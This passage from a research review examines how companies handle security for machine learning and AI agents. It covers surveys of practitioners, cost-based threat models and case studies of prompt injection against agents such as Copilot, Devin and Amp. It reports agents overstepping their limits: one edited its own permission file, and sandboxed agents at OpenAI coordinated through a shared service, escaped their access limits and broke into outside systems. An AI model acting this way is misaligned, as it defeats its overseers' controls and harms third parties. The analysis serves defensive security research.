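All 28 organisations said that the security of AI systems was important to their business. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. One security analyst said that the main threats were still targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. Only two named adversarial examples, although most academic research was about evasion.

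Both groups tended to assume that a supplier had already done the security work. Many security analysts thought popular machine learning libraries were secure against attack, probably because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released them. Ten organisations rented their models from suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and one respondent expected the supplier to make the models robust.

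Microsoft had faced a similar problem with ordinary software in 2001, when the Code Red worm exploited an error in a single line of the company's web server code. Microsoft then stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. That effort grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks that developers carry out throughout a project. Kumar and colleagues proposed extending it to machine learning. Microsoft's experience suggests that managers can make security part of a developer's job if they are willing to delay products for it.

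Smaller companies had fewer departments, but their staff also passed responsibility to others. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals refused to take part. Most participants had PhDs. Each described a machine learning project, drew it as a series of steps and marked where an attack might occur.

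Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned an ordinary security measure, such as encryption or passwords, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight mentioned something that would hinder an attack on the model itself, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Some, for example, had people check data to improve its quality. Four said that attacks on models were the concern of someone else, such as another team or a client. Bieringer and colleagues found no such tendency when the same people talked about ordinary security.

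These participants often mixed the two kinds of attack. One began by discussing evasion and ended by saying that the attacker would need to know which keys the company used, which is a matter of access control. This seems to contradict Mink and colleagues' finding that practitioners saw machine learning and security as separate fields, but both beliefs can lead to the same result. Someone who thinks an attacker must break into a server to fool a model will naturally leave the problem to whoever secures the server.

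### Whether practitioners judge the risk to be low

Seven of the 15 start-up participants doubted that anyone would want to attack their models or be able to. If they were right, companies may neglect these attacks because the risk is low, and it would matter much less that nobody is responsible for preventing them.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners recruited largely through online communities for people who work in machine learning. Participants answered questions about what attacks they had experienced or expected, what protection their organisations had, and why particular attacks did or did not matter to them.

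About half of participants (49.6%) rated their chance of suffering an attack within 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that someone or something had already bypassed one of their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five, who worked with self-driving vehicles, doubted that the attack was deliberate. In the most detailed case, workers who felt threatened by automation had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other 19 gave too little detail or described ordinary incidents such as data breaches.

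Grosse and colleagues also gave participants short descriptions of attacks. The table shows how often participants gave three common reasons for dismissing each attack, based on 40 to 51 replies per attack. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

| Attack | Outsiders lack access | Does not apply to this use | Doubts about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
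| Poisoning | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Evasion | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Copying the model | 7 | 13 | 3 |

Many of these reasons were specific and plausible. One participant's organisation got its training data from its own clinical studies, and another's did not let outsiders query its models. However, five people who dismissed evasion attacks talked about their training data, which evasion attacks do not alter.

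Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident, expected one or had used machine learning for longer. Their size made no significant difference. Companies may have added measures in response to risk, but those with more measures may also have noticed more incidents. The measures included general ones such as documentation and emergency plans, so a high count does not mean that a company had specifically protected its models. Participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning reported more concern and more measures.

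The survey contains little about responsibility, and its published results do not include a count of who was in charge. Asked an open question about their main security challenges, eight participants mentioned difficulty communicating risks, for example to "stakeholders".

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 whether outsiders could reach their training data, see inside their models, submit inputs or see outputs. Of the 203 who answered all four questions, about a third gave outsiders none of these kinds of access, and 44% let them only submit inputs and see outputs.

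Many published evasion attacks assume that the attacker can see inside the model and choose its inputs. Only 4.1% of the 271 participants allowed both, while 34.6% allowed the access needed for attacks that do not require seeing inside the model. Most of the latter attacks that Grosse and colleagues reviewed needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Few participants set their limit in that range, and they were more likely to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

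These answers support practitioners who say that academic attacks would not work against them, but some of these practitioners were probably too confident. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, more than half used some public data, which an attacker could tamper with before the company collected it. Almost half of all participants also adapted models made by others, which could already contain a backdoor. In such cases, part of the responsibility lies outside the company, whatever its own teams agree.

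Low risk probably explains much of the neglect at companies whose models outsiders cannot reach. It does not explain the behaviour of Mink and colleagues' participants who had never heard of these attacks, because they had not judged the risk. Their employers might have judged it, but with nobody watching for attacks, they would have had little evidence. Ownership can also be unclear because a company that expects no attacks has no reason to put anyone in charge of stopping them. The company may then fail to notice when the risk changes.

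Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether risk determines effort. The defence contractor in Mink and colleagues' study saw attacks constantly and had specialist colleagues, which fits that explanation. In Kumar and colleagues' study, all 28 organisations considered the problem important but only six would assign staff to it, which suggests that something besides low perceived risk held them back. However, it is easy to tell an interviewer that security is important, so these answers may overstate the organisations' concern.

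None of these studies used a random sample, so larger samples alone would not make their results representative. If Mink and colleagues had chosen their 21 participants at random, finding 20 without a defence would put the true share between about 76% and almost 100%, which is precise enough to show that defences were rare. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, nine people declined after seeing the questions because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to their work. The survey may therefore overstate how much practitioners know and worry about attacks.

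Self-reports are fairly good evidence about assignments, since people usually know whether anyone has given them a task and whether they have met the security team. They are poor evidence about how often attacks happen, because people who don't look for attacks will seldom report any. To find out whether putting someone in charge of security makes a difference, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without such a person, preferably using budgets and incident records as well as interviews.

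### Responsibility for agents

Companies now give language models access to email, databases and payment systems, so older answers about exposure are a poor guide. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (February 2026) does not bring them up to date. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and studied 15 Carnegie Mellon University students who were enthusiastic about security.

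Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, were 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures of security background and 0.056 and 0.101 for machine learning. The researchers ran six tests of this kind, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The professionals also disagreed about whether companies should fill the gap by hiring security experts or by training their machine learning engineers.

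The students tried two security contests. In one, the task was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified orders for a cookie. Nine of the 15 students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. After the exercise, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security were unrelated.

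The most detailed recent evidence comes from a single company, IBM, where Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers came from different product teams, and all had worked on the risks of agents. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product, then listed the causes and consequences of one risk and the controls their team had used against it.

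Many of these developers took attacks seriously. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect every step from prompt injection. Nine limited the data or tools an agent could reach, and 11 filtered the information going into or out of it. In at least one project, security staff raised the alarm because an agent was trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other folders.

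Responsibility was still unclear. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but the team that had built the tool did not prioritise fixing it, so the developer's team had to work around it. Nine said that agents were too new for organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. Ignorance of attacks can't be the main reason here, though it might have been for Mink and colleagues' participants. Agents combine parts from several teams, so gaps in responsibility also arise between product teams.

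Lee and colleagues counted 15 people out of 35 who described the problem, but others may have had the same experience without mentioning it, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is, even at IBM. The risks included inaccurate answers and slow performance as well as attacks. The sample probably overstates awareness, because it contained only people who had already worked on risks. IBM also had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI, which smaller companies may lack.

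Developers who work alone have no security team, but many still pass responsibility to others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent agent developers in China for *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026). Only one brought up prompt injection unaided. Another described a viewer who typed "developer mode" and told a digital presenter to meow 100 times, and it began to do so.

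Developers in this group generally accepted that security was their job, but ten placed some of the responsibility on the platforms they used or on their users, and nine had postponed security work until their product grew or faced a definite threat. Thirteen admitted sending users' data to outside services or storing it without encryption. People therefore pass on responsibility when they depend on a much larger supplier, as well as when they work in separate departments.

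Some companies reduce security risk by limiting what agents can do. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied on restrictions such as letting agents read data but not change it. In 52% of the deployments, the users were the company's own employees. A team that has made these choices may reasonably spend less on other defences. But an agent that only reads data can still reveal confidential information in its answers, and the study describes systematic protection as unsolved for riskier uses outside the company.

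A security team given the whole job might also lack the knowledge to do it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), many security practitioners acknowledged that they did not understand what language models could do. They were discussing using the models in their own work, not protecting them, but both tasks require much of the same knowledge. One of them asked whether the vendor would be responsible if a model's mistake let an attacker encrypt a customer's files.

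The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes security as a responsibility shared by model developers, users and deployers, the organisations that put agents to work. The forum represents leading AI developers, who have an interest in sharing that responsibility. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that the deployer should be responsible, not the company that supplied the model. Practitioners in the same study replied that deployers may find it difficult to supervise every agent and decision.

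Users are often the least able to take their share of responsibility for security. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to vague instructions in the model's prompt, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, and concludes that researchers pay little attention to the protections companies use, while companies do not adopt the ones researchers prefer. With current products, users either approve so many actions that they tire of it or let the agent act unsupervised.

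*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* recommends that researchers supply ready-made protection, such as a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach) that a developer could add with a few simple commands. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants had wanted something similar for older models. They said that if they ever had to defend a model, they would first look for a software package or cloud service that already did it.

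## Attacks on deployed systems

Companies often leave it unclear who should protect a model, but attacks on working products give some idea of who could, because each attack suggests what someone would have needed to know to prevent the harm. Apruzzese and colleagues counted security papers and found that they concentrated heavily on neural networks and images. They also examined two companies' systems and a public contest, where knowledge of spammers, phishers and web pages mattered more than knowledge of how to optimise an attack on a model. Language models that act for their users have since made the model itself much easier to attack, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem can be fixed in the model.

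### Spam, phishing and a contest

A spammer on Facebook might want to post a pornographic image with a link that earns money. Researchers usually model the defence as a single classifier that inspects the post and allows or blocks it. Facebook has four layers of checks that the spammer must get past. The first looks for signs of a script rather than a person. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third compares its behaviour with that of ordinary users. Only the last layer examines the content, using deep learning models that recognise things like nudity and hate speech.

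The layers share information, so a suspicious account may get a lower limit on its posts even if Facebook doesn't block it. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer caught it. The first layer also stops the long runs of similar queries that many published attacks depend on.

Professional spammers earn so little per post that they have to post in bulk, which gives them away whatever their images look like. Someone who understood the spam business could have thought of detecting bulk posting without having heard of adversarial examples. However, Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much spam each layer of defence stops, so the case doesn't show which kind of expertise prevents the most harm.

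The second case concerns a security company's commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector combined several image classifiers and referred pages with uncertain scores to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 that imitated the most commonly targeted sites received uncertain scores. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The others they looked at differed from the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

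The 100 altered pages relied on simple tricks, such as cropped or blurred logos and missing company names. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they conceded that only the phishers could confirm this. The sample would also have missed successful optimised attacks, because these make a detector confidently wrong, and pages with confident scores would not have reached the analysts. Although the case is good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble, it therefore gives little reason to think that optimised attacks are rare.

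Preventing these errors would have taken knowledge of both phishing and machine learning. Analysts familiar with phishers' habits could have collected examples of the tricks, and machine learning engineers could then have retrained the classifiers on them.

The contest ran for 42 days in 2021. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not how it worked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had made.

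| Place | Queries | First and last submissions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Days 31 and 42 | Expert changes to the pages' code, by two people |
| 2 | 343 | Days 31 and 41 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | Days 5 and 12 | Expert changes, by one person |
| 4 | 9,982 | Days 17 and 42 | Probably automated |

Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest. But the contestant in third place finished alone in 12 days, and the team in fourth place probably automated most of its work. The public leaderboard also affected the result, because later teams knew how few queries they needed to win.

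A malware contest in 2020 had a similar outcome. The winning defence came from a team that included Konrad Rieck, who in 2011 had called for the security and learning communities to work together. The defence combined machine learning with known malware signatures and a check for attackers who sent repeated queries, and it stopped 77% of the submitted malware. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, using a simple technique that malware authors already knew.

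### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend cost-driven threat modelling, which extends the usual threat model to account for money and effort. Defenders first judge how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack. They then consider the damage it would do, and pay for a countermeasure only if the risk justifies the expense. The costs should include people's time and expertise as well as computing. More than a quarter of the papers the team surveyed did not mention costs.

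An invented example shows how a weaker attack can be the more likely one. Suppose a phisher can put up ten fake bank pages before the detector's makers notice the pattern, and each page that escapes detection earns $150. Blurring the bank's logo costs $20 and gets 20% of pages through. An optimised attack gets 80% through, but it takes a specialist a week and costs $2,000. The expected profits are

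blurred logo: 10 × 0.2 × $150 − $20 = $280

optimised attack: 10 × 0.8 × $150 − $2,000 = −$800.

A phisher with fewer than 22 pages will blur the logo because that earns more than the optimised attack, so the defender should first train the detector to recognise blurred logos. The two attacks are equally profitable at 22 pages, and the optimised attack earns more beyond that.

In July 2022, Battista Biggio and staff at the security company Sophos argued on Twitter, partly about whether attackers could reach such a scale. Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, said that attackers would have to build a tool that produced varied attacks with no obvious common features, which would be harder than finding an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anybody used them widely. Biggio replied that his side had never tried to beat a complete antivirus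 product, and had only wanted to show that some detection methods were much less secure than people thought. Apruzzese and colleagues considered both positions reasonable. Sophos was worried about attacks on many customers at once, while research papers tend to assume a subtler attacker.

The company that could have prevented a security failure may not be the one that pays for it. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine criminals who get ransomware past a detector and demand money from a company that bought the detector. If the customer pays, the detector's maker may lose nothing, because contracts for such products usually protect the maker when the product fails. If the customer refuses, the maker may earn a fee for helping to restore the files. Makers therefore have less reason to spend money on robust models than their customers might wish.

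### The weakest link

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier had reached a similar view of attackers by comparing machine learning with cryptography. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay on his site Schneier on Security, he recalled that academics had broken many ciphers but that attackers seldom bothered to, because the surrounding software, computers and people were much easier to attack. Schneier expected the same of machine learning. Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled as a gun, but an intruder who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", which a more robust model would not prevent.

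Schneier also saw limits to the comparison. Cryptography has much firmer mathematical foundations than machine learning, which Schneier called a "sloppy misunderstood mess". An attacker who uses a model's normal inputs is also using the system as its owners intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a computer and may be easier to repeat against many targets. Schneier wanted research on such attacks to continue, but predicted that models would become more secure as the science matured, leaving the surrounding software as the least secure part.

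*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), turns this into advice for companies. The three had posted a first version in 2023, and they build on Apruzzese and colleagues' work. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one of accuracy A − z. A share p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attacked input costs cₐ. They assume that the ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, while the robust model gets them wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice if

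cₐ p (A − z) > cₙ (1 − p) z.

The left side is what the company saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through additional errors on ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the condition becomes z < pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% hostile inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust models usually lose more accuracy than that, and training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

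The conclusion depends heavily on how much each kind of error costs. If an error on an attacked input costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can be 8.7 percentage points less accurate and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. For example, an ordinary borrower who should not have received a loan may return the money, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad.

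Raff and colleagues also judged how realistic attacks were for a typical company. They considered evasion realistic when the attacker has little or only partial knowledge of how the model works. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual records, could largely prevent attackers from recovering training data. Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic or impractical, and recommended that companies attach a cryptographic signature to each labelled example so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. A hospital could do this with its own scans, but nobody signs most of the text that language models learn from. The 2025 experiment in which 250 documents created a backdoor also makes their view of poisoning look too optimistic.

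Raff and colleagues then examined eight published cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face recognition system at a Chinese government tax office, and collected $77 million through false invoices. They proposed having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which requires security engineers rather than machine learning researchers. In another case, a badly configured web server exposed a face recognition service's training data and code to anybody. Robust training could have limited the consequences, but configuring the server properly would have prevented the leak.

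The main exception was Cylance, an antivirus product. Anyone could buy a copy and study it, and researchers found that adding certain harmless text to malware made the product accept it. Lowd and Meek had described much the same weakness in spam filters in 2005, so some knowledge of older research would have helped. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies, so this case needed machine learning expertise.

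Raff and colleagues still recommend robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security.

### Eleven attacks on agents

Prompt injection has already made some models easy to attack. An attacker doesn't need gradients or a specialist, only a message or web page that an agent will read. Schneier's emphasis has changed too. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes an article in which he and Barath Raghavan wrote that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science". A month later, in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) described prompt injection as the first of seven stages in a longer attack, which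 defenders can also stop at later stages. The two positions are compatible, since defenders can work on those stages while they wait for the scientific advances.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), posted in May and revised in November, more directly treats the subject as part of computer security. The 14 authors describe themselves as cybersecurity researchers with experience in operating systems, networks, formal methods and adversarial machine learning. They argue that engineers should treat the model inside an agent as a component that may fail or turn hostile at any time. They welcome more robust models but consider them insufficient, and argue that a separate program, called a reference monitor, should check every action the agent requests against an explicit policy.

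They give two reasons for not leaving these decisions to the model. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model may misjudge what the user has authorised, and an attacker can change the model's behaviour by changing its input. Engineers can also tighten a fixed policy without accidentally permitting something they had forbidden before, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

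Christodorescu and colleagues support their argument with eleven attacks on agents and the tools around them. They ask which of five principles each attack violated. Two are least privilege and complete mediation, from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list. The other three need more explanation:

- Secure information flow keeps data from reaching places it shouldn't, and keeps untrusted material from controlling what the agent does.
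- Tamper resistance protects the parts of the system that enforce the rules.
- The human weak link refers to attacks that work by deceiving whoever operates the system, which may now be an agent instead of a person.

The paper presents two of the cases in the main text and nine in an appendix. Its summary table and case descriptions don't always agree, so for the appendix cases, the table below marks principles that appear only in the summary table or only in the case description.

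| Case | Least privilege | Complete mediation | Information flow | Tamper resistance | Human weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: account takeover | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Command-line tools: harmful codes in output | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Computer-use agent: deceived by a web page | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: leaked emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Cursor: leaked credentials | Yes | Description only | Yes | Description only | |
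| Devin: files exposed online | Yes | | Yes | | |
| ChatGPT Operator: leaked personal details | | | Yes | | Summary only |
| Amp: agent changed its own settings | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Devin: leaked secrets | Yes | | Yes | | |

The two versions also differ over a case in the main text in which an attacker planted spyware in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The description mentions least privilege, but the summary table doesn't. These differences show that assigning principles to cases involves judgement, but they don't undermine the argument.

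According to their descriptions, all nine appendix cases violated secure information flow, five violated least privilege and four violated complete mediation. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because secure information flow forbids an agent from acting on a stranger's text or sending data to a stranger, and most of these attacks work by making it do one of these. Almost any successful prompt injection would therefore violate the principle.

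The cases differ in who could have prevented them. Amp, a coding agent, could edit the file that listed which commands it was allowed to run without asking. A security engineer with no knowledge of language models could have stopped it from editing that file. Devin, another coding agent, had a tool that could make any part of its file system public, and restricting the tool would have helped. The attack on the code editor Cursor worked only if a developer had turned off confirmation requests, so either the developer or whoever designed that option could have prevented it.

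The Operator case was harder because the agent's job was to visit websites and use accounts its owner had already logged in to, and the attack used those same abilities. Christodorescu and colleagues reject asking the user to approve every page, because users may lack the expertise or patience. They prefer sandboxing or information-flow controls, but say building these for such models is still an open problem.

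They attach a similar qualification to their proposed defence in all nine appendix cases. They claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks if somebody had fully implemented them, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a general-purpose agent. Tracking information is one difficulty. If an assistant summarises messages from 20 senders, the safe assumption is that the summary may contain something from every message, so it inherits all their restrictions. After a few such steps, almost everything the agent produces is too restricted to use.

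The choice of cases also limits the conclusions they can support. Ten of the eleven come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the paper's authors, who looks for such weaknesses. They seem to be demonstrations rather than crimes, so they show what attackers could do but not what is typical. The collection also can't show how often a well-trained model ignored a malicious instruction, because failed attacks don't become case studies.

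### Permissions and training

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, accept in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that an agent needs protection outside the model, but doubt that anybody can write all the rules in advance. Their example is an agent that fixes faulty software. Nobody knows which files it will have to read, change or run until it starts looking for the fault. A policy fixed at the start will either stop the agent from finishing or allow far more than it needs, so the policy has to change as the work proceeds. Attackers may then influence those changes by planting text where the agent will find it.

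Published tests can hide this problem. In AgentDojo, the most popular test of prompt injection against agents, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions. An agent whose defence permits no revisions could fail all six and still complete almost 94% of the tasks. Xiang and colleagues add that the existing tests use a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker would adjust to the defence.

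They conclude that a language model or other learned model must make some of the security decisions. This model should receive only a short, structured description of the proposed change, never the web page or email that prompted it, and should answer one narrow question. Christodorescu and colleagues dislike this solution because nobody can prove that such a model will apply the intended policy. But their alternative, software that translates ordinary language into formal rules, faces a similar difficulty. A rule against sharing "sensitive" data works only if "sensitive" is defined correctly, and the correct definition depends on the situation.

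Sometimes a harmful request looks entirely legitimate. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads online instructions to install a software package that seems relevant to the task, but that somebody has tampered with. The agent has permission to install packages, and people often follow such instructions without checking them either. The user or their employer may have to decide what is acceptable.

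OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks played on people. In one example from 2025, a message that looked like routine correspondence about staff records worked in half of OpenAI's tests. To recognise such a message, a filter would in effect have to detect a lie, often without knowing the background. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit, because the employer expects some customers to lie.

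But OpenAI reports that most attempts known to it to extract information from ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. When the model is fooled, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent out, and either blocks it or asks the user. Training therefore reduces how often the check interrupts users, which matters if frequent requests make them careless. OpenAI gives no figures for this, and it has an interest in presenting its training as effective. It had already conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

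Google DeepMind published figures for its own models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) call training a model on attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations, paired each with a response that ignored the planted instruction, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They then tested it with adaptive attacks optimised against the new model and compared it with Gemini 2.0. The table shows the success rates for three methods of finding an attack.

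| Agent's task | Method of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points. The training helped most against Beam Search, which produces strings of meaningless characters, and less against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write ordinary sentences. It barely affected TAP in the calendar task, which the developers had left out of the training data. A test with old attacks would have been misleading, because the success rate of attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% when the team reused them.

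Shi and colleagues also added a warning to the model's input telling it not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 10.8% of calendar tests, and in 6.2% when the model had also received the new training. Most of the reduction in this setting came from the warning, and training added a smaller improvement. But an attacker who can send many messages may still find 6.2% worthwhile, so the team recommends further defences outside the model.

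Shi and colleagues are therefore closer to the security researchers than the title *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* might suggest. Four of them helped design CaMeL, which runs an agent's plan through a separate program that enforces a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues cite CaMeL as an example of combining the two kinds of defence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which defence a company should rely on when the other fails.

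In 2026, protections outside the model failed at OpenAI. The company was training and evaluating agents in separate sandboxes, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. Without direction from any outside attacker, the agents communicated through a service that the sandboxes shared, got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

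Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the failure to incomplete mediation, insecure information flow and excessive privileges. In their view, engineers should have treated the shared service as part of the security boundary. This convincingly explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. An AI safety researcher would probably look first to the agents' training to answer that question. Each group can find a failure that its own methods might have prevented, and the incident alone can't show which remedy would have been more reliable.

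## Studies of who takes part in the research

Any view of what went wrong with a system implies a view of who should test the next one. A company worried about stolen data hires security testers and gives them access to its systems. When a chatbot insults people, those people may know more about the problem than the testers do, but the company is less likely to ask them. Lawyers and social scientists have studied these choices mostly through argument and interviews, and there are few figures on who takes part.

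### Attacks that protect people

Researchers who study attacks usually take the side of the system's owner. Albert, Penney and colleagues questioned this in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). The four authors included Schneier and a Microsoft researcher who had worked on the interviews at 28 organisations. They noted that governments, employers and landlords often use machine learning on people who have no say in it, can't opt out, and may have good reasons to attack it. In 2019 DARPA had announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", and Albert and colleagues asked who would be trying to deceive it.

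They gave three examples of attacks that could do some good. A photographer could slightly alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software would not recognise the protesters. Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a face recognition company had trained on their photograph, which might support a lawsuit. A researcher could copy a lender's model to check whether it used race or gender. A defence that stopped criminals from using these methods would also stop the photographer and the researcher.

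The lending example holds only if there is no easier way to find out. A regulator with the power to inspect the lender's model doesn't need to copy it. Membership inference can also do harm, for instance by revealing that a person's record was used to train a model for a particular disease. The case for evasion is stronger, because protesters can't realistically ask the police to leave them out.

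Albert and colleagues developed that case by imagining a state that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to patterned clothing that confuses the software, and the state hardens the software with free tools that researchers have published. When the protesters try specially printed glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Each defence is a sensible answer to the previous attack, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance.

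The techniques all existed in some form by 2020. The sequence is invented, and Albert and colleagues concede that it may seem far-fetched. A state might also adopt gait recognition because it works at a distance, even if nobody wore unusual glasses. Still, the example shows that researchers who publish a defence have little control over who uses it.

The same defences also protect people from fraud. Albert and colleagues themselves say that a face recognition system can't determine whether a masked person is "a protester or a bank robber". In the tax office case that Raff and colleagues described, criminals profited by getting past face recognition. Customers who open their bank accounts with their faces also want the software to resist disguises.

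Some defences help the bank's customers without hurting the protesters. Face recognition software typically gives a pair of images a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A thief trying to get into someone else's account needs a score above the threshold, while a protester trying to stay anonymous needs a score below it. Raising the threshold would therefore make the thief's task harder in the bank's system and the protester's task easier in a police system. But training the software to ignore glasses and masks makes it better at both stopping thieves and identifying protesters. A bank that wants this protection has to accept that the police may use the same method.

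Albert and colleagues therefore focused on customers and uses instead of asking researchers to stop work on defences. They borrowed their proposals from efforts to control commercial spyware. Companies would check their clients' human rights records, refuse to sell to some governments, and decline to help clients harden systems against protesters. Products would also record how clients used them and any attacks on them. This could backfire, because a record of attempts to evade face recognition might help police find the people who tried. Albert and colleagues admitted that voluntary rules had worked imperfectly against spyware.

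### What people mean by red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by playing its attacker. The US military used the term for war games in which some of its own forces acted as the enemy, and computer security companies adopted it for staged break-ins. By 2022 AI companies were also using it more narrowly, to mean typing requests into a model until it does something it shouldn't. This use spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

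Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, studied how the meaning of "red-teaming" changed. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events: a mass test of chatbots at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, a test of election information with local officials and other experts, and an event in a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and referrals from earlier interviewees, and did not aim for a representative sample. One of the two organisations behind the study, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had also helped host the DEF CON event. The interviews they quote date from the second half of 2023, before companies gave many models the ability to take actions.

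Singh and colleagues apply Gieryn's idea of boundary work and Abbott's idea of jurisdiction to these testers. Will Pearce, who works in cybersecurity, told them that much of what AI companies called red teaming was routine checking that the companies should have done before release. He said, "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered." Another interviewee, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies were using people with no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. Both criticisms are about quality, but they also reserve the work for people with a security background.

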